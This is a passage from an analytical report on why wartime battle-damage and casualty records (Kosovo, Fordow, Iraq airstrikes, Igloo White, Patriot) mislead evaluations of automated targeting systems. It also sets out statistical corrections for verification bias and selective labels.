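| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

*Newsweek*'s figure of 14 includes only tanks. The other 12 wrecks in that category were self-propelled guns, according to *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

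The larger gap arose because NATO and the inspectors counted different things. *Disjointed War*, a study from the research organisation RAND, explains that NATO counted a "successful strike" when at least two sources indicated that an aircraft had delivered its weapons on what appeared to be a valid target, so a strike could count as successful without destroying anything. One of the sources could be the pilot's own report.

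In Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000), John Barry, one of the *Newsweek* reporters, criticized the quality of the second source. He wrote that 55% of the validated hits had only one source besides the pilot, and that for just over four in ten of these, that source was a flash seen by a satellite. On those figures, more than a fifth of all the validated hits rested on evidence that a bomb had gone off, with little evidence of what it had hit. Stephen Aubin, defending the Air Force in the same pages, replied that the second source in such cases had been strong enough to remove all doubt, but he did not explain how a flash could identify a tank.

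The inspectors also thought that pilots had misidentified vehicles from high altitude. At many places where a pilot had reported destroying a tank or personnel carrier, they found destroyed vehicles of other kinds, some of them civilian.

The Air Force's main defence was that the Serbs had removed the missing wrecks. Rebecca Grant, who had consulted for the Air Force on its analysis of the campaign, made this case in *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000). Armies routinely clear damaged equipment from a battlefield, the Serbs had about a hundred heavy transporters, and the inspectors did not start until early July, weeks after the Serbs began to withdraw. All 26 wrecks were beyond repair, as one would expect if the Serbs had taken everything worth saving.

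The physical evidence fits this defence poorly. The inspectors visited nearly every site that pilots had named and found no drag marks, although General John Corley, who led NATO's assessment, said that the marks were clearly visible in several places. Barry added that the inspectors found no debris in the craters either. Near Mount Pastrik, where a pilot described a B-52 strike that had destroyed "quite a few vehicles", they found no wrecks or fragments. Yugoslavia's declarations under an arms control treaty showed 1,025 tanks before the war and 1,016 after it. Yugoslavia compiled those figures itself, and they would still include any tank that NATO had damaged and Yugoslavia had repaired, so they are better evidence that NATO destroyed few tanks than that it hit few.

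RAND's analysts concluded that the damage remained uncertain but that bombing had probably destroyed few vehicles outright. The number of tanks that NATO put out of action could be between 26 and 93 or outside that range, because neither figure is a count of them.

Few of the people arguing were neutral. Barry, who had a story to defend, quoted NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, as saying that he could not go back to political leaders and tell them "we made a mistake". Grant wrote that counts of destroyed tanks were being used in a contest between the Army and the Air Force over what air power could do.

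### Fordow, 2025

In Kosovo, inspectors could at least examine the craters on the ground. In June 2025, American bombers dropped a dozen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant deep inside a mountain, and American forces also struck the nuclear sites at Natanz and Isfahan. Overhead images could show holes in the mountain and collapsed entrances, but not the machinery below. President Trump nevertheless announced that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's enrichment facilities.

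A first assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency leaked within days. Its analysts thought the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months, according to the Associated Press' *New U.S. intelligence report suggests Iran's nuclear program only set back* (2025). Officials disagreed even about the assessment's contents. In a report carried by Michigan Public (2025), one official described the damage to critical infrastructure at Fordow as "limited", while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the assessment indicated "moderate to severe" damage.

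The assessment was preliminary and low-confidence, as Hegseth said when he dismissed it, and CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* notes that most first assessments rest on limited and possibly wrong information. But low confidence meant that the damage might be either greater or smaller than the analysts thought. Trump called the intelligence "very inconclusive" but insisted in the same remarks that "It was obliteration" (Newsday, 2025), a claim that inconclusive intelligence could not support.

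The two camps were also partly answering different questions. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was describing physical damage when he spoke of severe damage and destruction at all three sites, and he left the detailed assessment to the intelligence agencies. Whether Iran had lost months or years was a question about function, and it depended on how many centrifuges had survived and whether Iran could still reach its enriched uranium. Just Security reported that Hegseth cited American, Israeli and international statements to argue that Iran had been set back by years.

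A year later the most important facts were still missing. In June 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency had not been able to inspect the bombed sites and had no information on Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). In July satellite pictures showed repairs at two other sites but no restoration work at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*. Experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) judged that key sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still hold enough highly enriched uranium to make up to ten bombs after further processing.

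The lack of rebuilding is hard to reconcile with a setback of only a few months, although Iran may have chosen to work elsewhere. Obliteration also seems doubtful, given a stockpile that might supply ten bombs. Because the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, the later evidence cannot show what the June 2025 strikes achieved on their own.

### Civilian deaths in Iraq

Attackers tend to overcount the enemy equipment they destroy and undercount the civilians they kill. The best evidence for the undercount comes from the American-led air war against Islamic State. Khan and Gopal (2017) visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted*, soon after Islamic State lost the territory.

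The two journalists picked three areas (a small town, a larger one and a crowded district of Mosul) and visited all 103 airstrike sites in them, because choosing only strikes that had already drawn complaints would have exaggerated the problem. They interviewed witnesses, dug through rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, compared satellite pictures from before and after, and mapped the houses where Islamic State members had lived. They checked each allegation with local officials, security forces or health workers.

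Iraq's air force had also bombed these areas, so Khan and Gopal gave the coordinates of the 103 sites to American analysts, who classed 30 as probable coalition strikes because they lay within 50 metres of a strike in the coalition's log. Six of the 30 had killed civilians, at least 21 people in total. When Khan and Gopal widened the limit to 600 metres, they had 65 strikes, 15 of which had killed a total of at least 54 civilians. With either limit, at least one strike in five had killed a civilian. The coalition's own data showed 89 such strikes out of more than 14,000 in Iraq, or one in 157, so the rate found on the ground was 31 times as high.

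Six of the 30 strikes were deadly, but a sample that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 39%. Even 8% would be roughly 12 times the official rate. A harder problem is that all three areas were built up, while the official rate covers the whole country, including strikes on open ground, so the factor of 31 may not hold for Iraq as a whole. On the other hand, the sample left out western Mosul, where the toll may have been the worst of the war.

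Comparing the counts for a single place avoids this difficulty. Khan and Gopal found that 13 of 40 airstrikes in about one square mile of the town of Qaiyara had killed a total of 43 civilians. The coalition had acknowledged one civilian death in or near the town, and the Iraqi air force had acknowledged none.

The coalition did not routinely send investigators to the sites of its strikes. When outsiders reported deaths, it searched its log for a matching strike and often rejected the report because it found none. But the log was incomplete. The nearest strike it listed was 600 metres from Qaiyara's water plant, although the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the coalition's former commander, argued that critics relied on scant information and could not match the coalition's detailed assessments. The coalition did have records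 that outsiders lacked, but it could not determine from records of its own flights who had been inside a house.

Armed forces sometimes record the civilians they kill as enemies. In September 2015 the coalition bombed two neighbouring houses in Mosul, killing four members of the Razzo family, and posted a video of the strike that described the target as a car-bomb factory. A drone had filmed the property beforehand for 95 minutes over three days. The analysts saw no weapons and no women or children outdoors, and took this as consistent with an Islamic State headquarters. In a later article, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Khan describes a 2016 raid near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar in which American forces hit houses but reported killing 85 fighters.

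In only about a third of the deadly strikes in their sample, Khan and Gopal thought that civilians had died because they were close to Islamic State. In about half, they could find no Islamic State target nearby, so those strikes were probably false positives. Video of such a strike looks like a success because the bomb hits the house it was aimed at, even though it is the wrong house.

### The effect on an AI system's record

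If software had nominated the targets in these campaigns and its makers had used the attacker's assessments to score it, some errors in those assessments would have made the software look better than it was, and others worse.

| What happens | How the assessment may record it | The software looks |
|---|---|---|
| Two crews claim one tank, or a crew bombs an old wreck | Two successes | Too good |
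| The target is a decoy or a misidentified vehicle | Success | Too good |
| The dead are civilians, recorded as fighters | Success | Too good |
| The software misses a real target | Nothing | Too good |
| The bomb misses a correctly nominated target | Failure | Too bad |
| The damage is underground, or the enemy removes the wreck | Failure or unconfirmed | Too bad |
| The crew flees an undamaged tank | Failure | Too bad |

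Analysts cannot assume that these errors will cancel out. Suppose an air force strikes all 12 vehicles that the hypothetical software nominated, of which eight were correct. The other four are a decoy, an old wreck and two farmers' trucks. If analysts record 12 vehicles destroyed, the software's precision appears to be 100% instead of 67%. Now suppose the enemy tows away four of the real targets before a satellite passes over, and the analysts count only visible wrecks. They record eight successes out of 12, which gives the correct precision, but four of those eight are the software's mistakes.

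Errors in the attacker's favour are also more likely to go uncorrected. A commander who believes that a target has survived has reason to order another look or another strike, as happened at Tallil. Once assessors judge a target destroyed, the attacker has much less reason to check what it was. After the Razzo strike, an internal review found the family's claim credible within six weeks, but the coalition left the strike out of its public count of civilian deaths for more than a year, until two journalists pressed the case.

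## What happened when earlier automated systems were judged by their war records?

Long before Maven, two American systems used computers to help find targets. Igloo White tracked trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos, and Patriot shoots down missiles and aircraft. Officials cited each system's war record as proof of success, but each record turned out to support much less than they had claimed.

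### Igloo White

By 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had lost faith in the bombing of North Vietnam. A group of university scientists proposed an alternative, a barrier of mines and sensors across the routes that supplied North Vietnamese forces in the South. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), most of the plan came to nothing. The surviving part, Igloo White, was a surveillance network over the jungle roads of southern Laos that began operating in December 1967.

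Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors along the trail. Some hung in the trees and picked up engines and voices, while others stuck in the ground like darts and picked up vibrations. Circling planes relayed the signals to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where two IBM computers stored a map of the trail and the position of every sensor.

The sensors lay in lines along the roads, so a passing convoy set them off one after another, and the order and timing of the signals gave its direction and speed. If two sensors 500 metres apart went off 100 seconds apart, the trucks were moving at five metres a second and should reach a point three kilometres farther on in ten minutes. In an operation called Commando Bolt, jet crews used radio navigation to bomb such a point at the predicted time, often at night and without seeing a truck. The centre also proposed truck parks and supply dumps as targets,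 which was effectively target nomination.

During the Vietnam War, wind, thunder and frogs set off the American sensors meant to detect traffic on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, and the North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail to create false signals. *Igloo White* (Caine, 1970), an Air Force report written during the war, puts the early loss of data at 40 to 60%, falling to about 17% by early 1969.

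Two checks on the truck counts had different results. Caine cites an Air Force study in which the centre's counts came "amazingly close" to what the pilots of observation planes saw. But *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the Air Force's official history, describes Captain Eugene Taylor's analysis of four nights in March 1971. Taylor concluded that at most 59.5% of a night's sensor activations came from trucks that the centre had not already counted that night. A truck that stopped for repairs and then drove on was counted twice. Both findings could be right, because a line of sensors can register every passing truck correctly while the night's total still counts some trucks more than once.

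### Counting dead trucks

The Seventh Air Force, which ran the bombing, reported its results for each dry season, when most of the trucks moved.

| Dry season | Trucks claimed destroyed or damaged |
|---|---|
| 1968–69 | about 6,000 |
| 1969–70 | about 10,000 |
| 1970–71 | 20,926, later reduced by about 1,500 |
| 1971–72 | 10,689 |

Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, insisted that the claims were sound because a truck had to "blow or burn" before his crews counted it as destroyed. But this rule still depended on someone seeing that happen, usually at night and from thousands of feet up.

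The best evidence came from the AC-130, a transport plane fitted with cannon, infrared sensors and a television camera that worked in low light. The Air Force credited AC-130s with 12,741 of the trucks claimed in 1970–71. Crews tried to videotape the attacks, but fires and explosions blinded the cameras, and analysts could confirm no more than half of the reported hits. Even a confirmed hit did not always destroy the truck. New counting criteria later cut the season's total by only about 7%. The AC-130's reputation didn't suffer. *Fixed Wing Gunships in SEA* (Cole, 1971), another Air Force study, praised its "proficiency as a truck killer".

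The claims were also hard to reconcile with the number of trucks North Vietnam had. The centre at Nakhon Phanom estimated that about 3,375 trucks were working in southern Laos at any one time, so the claims for 1970–71 amounted to six times that number in less than seven months. General William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, later said that claims had at times been double the enemy's total stock of trucks, though he still thought the campaign had worked.

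Other agencies marked the figures down. In April 1971 the staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote that most American officials, including Air Force officers, took off about 30%. The Central Intelligence Agency, which had agents among the enemy, and the Defense Intelligence Agency took off 75%, which would reduce a claim of 20,000 trucks to 5,000. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls that discount arbitrary, and a flat percentage could not show which claims were wrong.

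The magazine also quotes Eduard Mark, an Air Force historian who partly defended the claims. He found that North Vietnam imported roughly as many trucks as the Air Force said it had destroyed, though he did not think this proved the claims. The match is weak evidence, because an army buys trucks for reasons other than replacing losses. North Vietnam greatly increased its orders in 1971, and Nalty notes that 80% of the Soviet-supplied vehicles arrived at least six weeks before it invaded the South in March 1972, so they may well have been for the invasion.

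### Circular evidence

The Air Force used Igloo White's sensors to find trucks and also to help estimate how many got through. This made the evidence for the system's performance partly circular, because it assumed that the sensors worked.

Analysts assumed that a truck had unloaded or been destroyed if it entered a sector of the trail and did not promptly leave. But the truck might have broken down or turned onto a road without sensors. Suppose 100 trucks enter a sector, bombs destroy 10, and 30 take an unknown bypass. The sensors at the far end count 60, so the Air Force appears to have stopped 40 trucks when it has stopped only 10. If the enemy builds another bypass, the count at the far end falls again and the bombing looks even more successful.

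In 1971 the centre tried placing extra sensors beyond the bombing points, partly to show how many trucks had survived each attack. Nalty reports that the longer lines mainly gave drivers more room to find a bypass or a hidden parking place. Trucks that never reached the extra sensors might therefore have survived. A false alarm could also look like a successful attack. If thunder set off a line of sensors and jets bombed the road, the signals would stop when the storm moved on, just as they would if the bombs had destroyed a convoy.

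Other evidence about these strikes was thin. Between October 1970 and April 1971, crews reported 338 trucks destroyed in 2,586 Commando Bolt attacks on moving traffic, and bad weather often hid the results. Major General Alton Slay, who directed operations for the Seventh Air Force, doubted that anyone could prove the method had "killed a single truck". His doubt was about proof, and bombs may still have hit trucks without anyone seeing it.

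Sensor data also shaped estimates of the whole campaign. The Seventh Air Force first reported that 11.7% of the 60,158 tons of cargo entering Laos in the 1970–71 season had survived the journey. Momyer later put the share reaching troops in South Vietnam at about a quarter.

In the spring of 1972, North Vietnamese tanks appeared in South Vietnam after travelling the length of the trail undetected. More than three years of sensor reports had not revealed that the system was missing such traffic, because the sensors covered only the roads where they had been placed. Slay conceded that many of the enemy's routes and bypasses were "not even known to us".

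The invasion showed that a great deal had got through, but not how many trucks the bombing had destroyed. Finding out would have required inspectors on the roads or reliable North Vietnamese records. More than 30 years later, American historians still had not agreed on a figure.

### Patriot in 1991

A Patriot battery has a radar and a computer that track approaching objects, classify them and guide missiles towards them. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and television viewers watched Patriots launch to intercept them. On 15 February, President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Patriot factory that the system had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds it had engaged.

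Claims about the Patriot's success shrank over the next year and a half. The Army's project manager for Patriot said it had succeeded against 70% of the Scuds. GAO, the congressional auditor, told Congress in April 1992 that the two main documents he relied on did not support that figure. A revised Army assessment counted warheads destroyed in 52% of engagements. In September, GAO reported that there was strong evidence the Patriot had destroyed its target for only about 9% of engagements.

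Part of the fall came from a change in what people were counting. The Patriots of 1991 did not have to strike a Scud directly, because they exploded nearby and sprayed it with fragments. An "intercept" could therefore mean any of several things:

- The Patriot reached the Scud and exploded near it.
- Fragments hit some part of the Scud.
- The Scud missed the defended area, or its warhead exploded with less than full force.
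- The Patriot destroyed the warhead.

An intercept could meet the loosest of these definitions even if the Scud still landed on a city and exploded. Iraqi Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, so a Patriot might hit a piece of the rocket's body while the warhead kept falling.

The break-up made the evidence on the ground misleading too. The Army's scorers, a small team drawn largely from the Patriot programme, treated a shattered missile or a dud warhead as a sign of an intercept. But some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and landed as duds. Without comparing the two groups, nobody could tell how many of the duds Patriots had caused. Many of the Scuds credited to Patriot had also come down in the desert or the sea, where they would have done little damage anyway.

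Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues looked for evidence outside the Army's records by studying television footage of the engagements. According to a separate report, GAO (1992), Postol relied heavily on 140 videos and concluded that Patriot had destroyed no Scud warheads and had not reduced damage in the areas it defended.

Patriot's defenders replied that news footage could not support such a conclusion. Experts from universities, industry and government told GAO that the videos lacked depth, the image quality was poor and the missiles were hard to see. And a camera taking 30 pictures a second records a Scud falling at two kilometres a second only once every 67 metres, so the explosion that mattered could happen between two pictures.

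The objections are strong against using the videos to measure how closely a Patriot passed a Scud. They are weaker when a video shows a large explosion on the ground after the Patriot has burst, since that suggests the warhead survived. Even then, a viewer would need to know that the explosion came from the same Scud and not from falling debris or a stray Patriot. The videos therefore gave good reason to doubt the Army's figures, but were weak evidence that Patriot had destroyed no warheads.

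GAO's 9% covers only engagements with physical proof of success, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments embedded in it. In another 16%, the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The remaining three-quarters may have been successes or failures. The true success rate could therefore be well above 9%, but GAO concluded that nobody could determine it because the Army had not collected the necessary data during the war.

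Washington at first described the defence against Scud missiles as flawed but effective. Correcting that assessment took about 19 months from the end of the fighting, along with pressure from Congress, outside critics and auditors who asked to see the evidence behind each claimed success. By October 1992, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* was reporting serious new doubts about the defence.

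Investigators learned more from a single Patriot failure. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers, according to a GAO report quoted by The Register (2004). The Patriot battery there had failed to track the Scud because of a software error that grew the longer the system ran, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. The number 0.1 cannot be stored exactly in binary, so the stored value was too small by about one ten-millionth. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so its calculated time was wrong by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place.

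GAO published this explanation within a year of the attack on the barracks at Dhahran. Two weeks before the attack, the Army had received Israeli data showing a loss of accuracy, but it did not fix the problem in time. A success rate per engagement could not have exposed the fault, because it would have left out the deadliest failure of the war, in which the battery never engaged the Scud.

### Patriot in 2003

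When American-led forces invaded Iraq in 2003, Patriot's record against missiles looked much better. Defense Science Board (2005), the report of a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Based on observations from other sensors, the panel called eight of these engagements successes. It judged the ninth a probable success. The missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight, but the evidence of Patriot's success was still far better than what the Army had in 1991.

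The Army claimed a perfect record for Patriot, nine out of nine. *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003) quotes Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group, who objected that the Army's own report listed 23 Iraqi launches. One of those missiles blew itself up, and Patriot was not required to stop missiles that threatened nothing it was defending. The Army's score was fair for the defended areas, but it did not mean that Patriot had stopped every missile Iraq fired.

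Patriots also shot down two allied aircraft, one American and one British, killing three crew members, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the pilot of an American fighter mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy battery and fired on it.

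An early suspected cause of the Patriot friendly-fire incidents was a broken transponder, the device that answers a coded radio signal to identify an aircraft as friendly. In April 2003 the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* called such a simple fault an unlikely explanation for three separate incidents. Postol pointed out in the article that the Iraqi air force was grounded, so Patriots had no reason to fire at any aircraft.

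The Defense Science Board found that several causes had combined. The identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises before the war. Patriot batteries also received too little information from other radars and command posts, so a crew could be almost alone in judging what was on its screen. Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. This made sense against a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow, but in 2003 Iraqi missiles were rare and many allied aircraft were flying.

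The crews' training had followed the same priorities. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, the officers controlling Patriot had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. Those 12 years began with the Gulf War, which made Patriot famous for stopping missiles.

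Patriot could have such a good record against missiles and still be dangerous to its own side because missiles were rare compared with friendly flights. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had only nine missiles to stop. It wrongly destroyed two aircraft, fewer than one per 20,000 flights. But the panel's summary lists only 11 objects that Patriots fired at, nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so precision was 82% and almost one target in five was a friend. In a war with 900 missiles and the same number of flights, the same error rate per flight would have given a precision above 99%.

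The score against missiles could not have revealed this, because it counted only enemy missiles. It measured how Patriot performed against real targets, but not how often the system mistook something else for one. The two losses did reveal it, and the facts were beyond dispute because the allies knew whose aircraft were missing, where they had been flying and which batteries had fired. The deaths also forced the armed forces to examine each step, from the identification signal to the label on the screen and the crew's decision. After a successful intercept, they had less reason to ask whether the crew had checked the computer's judgement.

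The panel reported in January 2005, less than two years after the losses. It still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, but recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also warned that the data were often too limited to establish the exact causes of the incidents. Its public summary does not include how often a Patriot misclassified a friendly aircraft and the crew held fire, so the two aircraft lost are only a minimum count of the software's errors.

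## How can an error rate be estimated when few targets are ever checked?

The allies discovered that Patriot had mistakenly shot down two of their aircraft in 2003 because they knew which aircraft were missing. Nobody has a comparable record of the people, vehicles and buildings that an AI system examines in enemy territory. Analysts have to estimate the system's error rate from the cases someone has managed to check, which are usually few and rarely representative. Statisticians in medicine and criminal justice face the same problem, and their methods can partly correct for it.

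### Base rates in a large population

Suppose a system examines 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are real targets. Its recall is 90%, so it flags 27,000 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 970,000, or 9,700 people. Its precision is therefore 27,000 out of 36,700, about 74%.

If the system wrongly flags 2% of the others instead of 1%, the number of false positives doubles to 19,400 and precision falls to about 58%. A developer could easily miss that difference, because in a test on 100 people who are not targets it amounts to one extra mistake.

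The general formula, for a base rate *b*, a recall *r* and a false alarm rate *f* among everyone else, is:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The base rate is also uncertain, because it depends on how many members an armed group has and who counts as a member. If there are 15,000 real targets instead of 30,000, and the false alarm rate is the original 1%, precision is again about 58%.

The first version of this system has a recall of 90% and a precision of 74%, and it classifies 98.7% of all the people correctly. Israel's Lavender was reported to be "90% accurate", which on its own could refer to any of these measures.

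### Verification bias

Precision would be simple to measure if someone checked every target after the attack. In a hypothetical campaign, an air force attacks 1,000 targets, 700 of them valid. Investigators later establish what the target was in 40% of the valid cases but only 10% of the invalid ones.

| | Valid | Invalid | Total | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 70% |
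| Confirmed either way | 280 | 30 | 310 | 90% |
| Never confirmed | 420 | 270 | 690 | 61% |

The record shows 90% precision when the truth is 70%, although all 310 findings are correct. This is verification bias.

Valid targets can be easier to confirm than mistaken ones. An ammunition store explodes a second time when bombed, and a dead commander's comrades may talk about him on the phone, but a dead farmer leaves no such trace in the attacker's intelligence. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a US Joint Staff study by Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, identified mistaken identity as the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan and found that air strikes were harder to assess afterwards than other attacks. Reliable casualty numbers existed only from 2009, the eighth year of the war. CNA wrote that official counts of civilians killed by drones in Pakistan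 could be too low, partly because of misidentification and the weakness of assessments from the air.

The bias can also make the error rate look too high. Suppose human rights investigators follow up complaints from relatives, and so check 40% of the invalid strikes in the same campaign but only 10% of the valid ones. Of the 190 targets they check, 70 are valid, or 37%. The air force could then report that 90% of checked targets were valid and its critics could report 37%, even if both sides had classified every target they checked correctly.

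### The Begg and Greenes correction

Medical screening has the same problem. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* explains that men usually have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a blood test gives a high reading, so there is little information on how many men with low readings have the disease. In 1983 Begg and Greenes published a correction that takes the rate of illness among checked patients with a given test result and applies it to unchecked patients with the same result.

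Suppose software examines 1,000 vehicles and nominates 100 as targets. Analysts check 80 of the nominated vehicles and find 60 real targets. They also check 90 of the 900 vehicles that the software passed over and find nine more real targets. Among the checked vehicles, the software found 60 of 69 real targets, a recall of 87%. But 75% of the checked nominations were real targets, which implies 75 among all 100 nominations. Of the checked vehicles that the software passed over, 10% were real targets, which implies 90 among all 900. The corrected recall is 75 out of 165, or 45%.

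Precision is 75% with or without the correction because the analysts chose what to check based only on the software's output. If other information also influences the choice, precision becomes biased too, according to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*.

Analysts can correct for such influences if they have recorded them. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 attacked targets were in open country, where 90% were valid, and 400 were in a city, where 40% were. Inspectors reach half the rural sites and a tenth of the urban ones. They find 286 valid targets out of 340, or 84%. Applying the correction separately to each area gives 540 valid rural targets and 160 valid urban ones, for a total of 700 out of 1,000, which matches the true rate of 70%.

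The correction works here because within each area the inspectors were as likely to reach an invalid target as a valid one. In symbols, where *X* stands for the recorded facts, Begg and Greenes assume that

P(valid | nominated, *X*, checked) = P(valid | nominated, *X*)

*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* states the same condition in medical terms: the disease may affect who gets checked, but only through the test result and the other recorded information.

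This assumption fails in the campaign where investigators confirmed 40% of valid cases and 10% of invalid ones. If nothing in the records explains the difference between those rates, the correction counts 90% of the 690 unconfirmed targets as valid too, so the estimate stays at the misleading 90%.

The method also becomes unstable when analysts have verified few missed targets. If they had checked only nine of the 900 vehicles that the software passed over and found one real target, the method would estimate 100 missed targets and a recall of 43%. If they had found none, it would estimate a recall of 100%.

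*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, identified 51 methods for studies in which some patients' true condition was never verified. Some of these methods work even when a case's true status affects whether it gets checked, but they require information or assumptions from outside the record. In the example, the analyst would need to know or assume how many times more likely investigators were to confirm a valid case than an invalid one. Dividing the odds that a confirmed case was valid, 280 to 30, by that number gives the true odds.

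| Valid cases are likelier to be confirmed by a factor of | True precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 4 | 70% |
| 10 | 48% |

Nothing in the 310 confirmed cases shows which row is right.

### Bounds

An analyst who cannot defend any such factor can still give a range. Precision is 28% if all 690 unconfirmed targets were invalid and 97% if all of them were valid. The General Accounting Office did much the same when it estimated the chance that a planned F-117 strike hit its target at between 41% and 60%, depending on how many of the doubtful hits were real.

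Economists call this approach partial identification. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues for reporting such ranges openly and criticises the "incredible certitude" of exact figures that rest on assumptions nobody can support. A range from 28% to 97% shows how much of the reported 90% comes from an assumption about the unconfirmed targets, though it is of little use to a commander.

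Extra assumptions narrow the range, and readers can judge each one. For example, if unconfirmed targets were valid no more often than confirmed ones, the upper limit would drop from 97% to 90%. More evidence also narrows the range, but how investigators choose the cases matters. The range is 69 percentage points wide because 69% of the cases are unconfirmed, so even doubling the number of confirmed cases would leave it 38 points wide. If investigators instead checked a random sample of 100 of the 690 unconfirmed cases, they would probably find about 61 valid targets, which would put overall precision near 70%, give or take seven points.

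### Rejected nominations

The discussion so far has covered precision on strikes that took place, where investigators could in principle check every target that mattered. But if an officer rejects a nomination, there is no strike to assess. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases that person, so the judge's choices determine which predictions anyone can score.

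Suppose software examines 10,000 buildings and nominates 1,000. Officers approve 600 and reject 400. Inspectors later reach all 600 bombed buildings and find that 540 were valid targets. The resulting 90% precision is for the software and the officers' review combined. The software's own precision could be anywhere from 54%, if every rejected nomination was wrong, to 94%, if every one was right.

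Officers may reject a real target because there are civilians next door or because they need the aircraft elsewhere, so a rejection doesn't prove that the software was wrong. Suppose 100 of the 400 rejected nominations were valid. The software's precision is then 64%. If headquarters sees the 90% record and persuades officers to trust the software and approve every nomination, the share of strikes aimed at valid targets will fall from 90% to 64%. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn more generally that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate how well an algorithm performs.

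Recall is even harder to estimate, because the strike record does not show how many of the 9,000 buildings that the software passed over were real targets. Recall could be anywhere from 6%, if all of them were, to 100%, if none were.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a similar problem from his work with a small-loans company. He could easily test software that was stricter than the loan officers, because the company had repayment data on loans that the software would have refused. But it had no repayment data on applicants whom the officers had refused and the software would have accepted, because those loans were never made. In targeting, the untestable cases are those in which the software would attack and people would not, and these cases matter most to anyone thinking of giving the software more authority.

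Analysts might try to estimate the error rate among rejected nominations by comparing them with similar approved ones. But officers may have acted on something they never wrote down, such as a doubt about an informant. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such unrecorded influences leads to misleading evaluations. Some rejected nominations also have no similar approved ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that cases people find very easy to reject never enter the labelled data. If officers always refuse to bomb hospitals, the software could nominate every hospital in a city and none of those errors would appear in the strike record.

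Lakkaraju and colleagues offer a partial solution called contraction, which relies on decision-makers having different approval rates. Suppose one officer approves 95% of nominations and another approves 60%. Analysts then have outcomes for nearly all the nominations the first officer received. They discard that officer's approvals, starting with those in which the software had least confidence, until the remaining approvals equal 60% of the nominations that officer received. They then compare the share of invalid targets among the remaining strikes with the second officer's share. If the share among the remaining strikes is lower, the software's confidence scores separate good nominations from bad ones better than the second officer does.

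The comparison is fair only if both officers receive similar nominations and there is reliable information about the outcomes of the strikes that went ahead. Courts routinely record whether a defendant turned up, but a headquarters may never learn who was in a house it struck. The data also exist only because one officer approved almost every nomination, which in war means bombing doubtful targets.

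Even a randomised trial can leave the error rate unknown. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gave a judge an algorithm's advice in a random selection of bail hearings. Their design can measure how much the advice changes the rate of wrong decisions, but not the rate itself, because nobody knows what the defendants who had to pay bail would have done if released without paying.

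### Contaminated labels

An analyst can at least count missing outcomes. But a complete record may still be wrong if the attacker labels the dead as combatants because they died in an attack on combatants.

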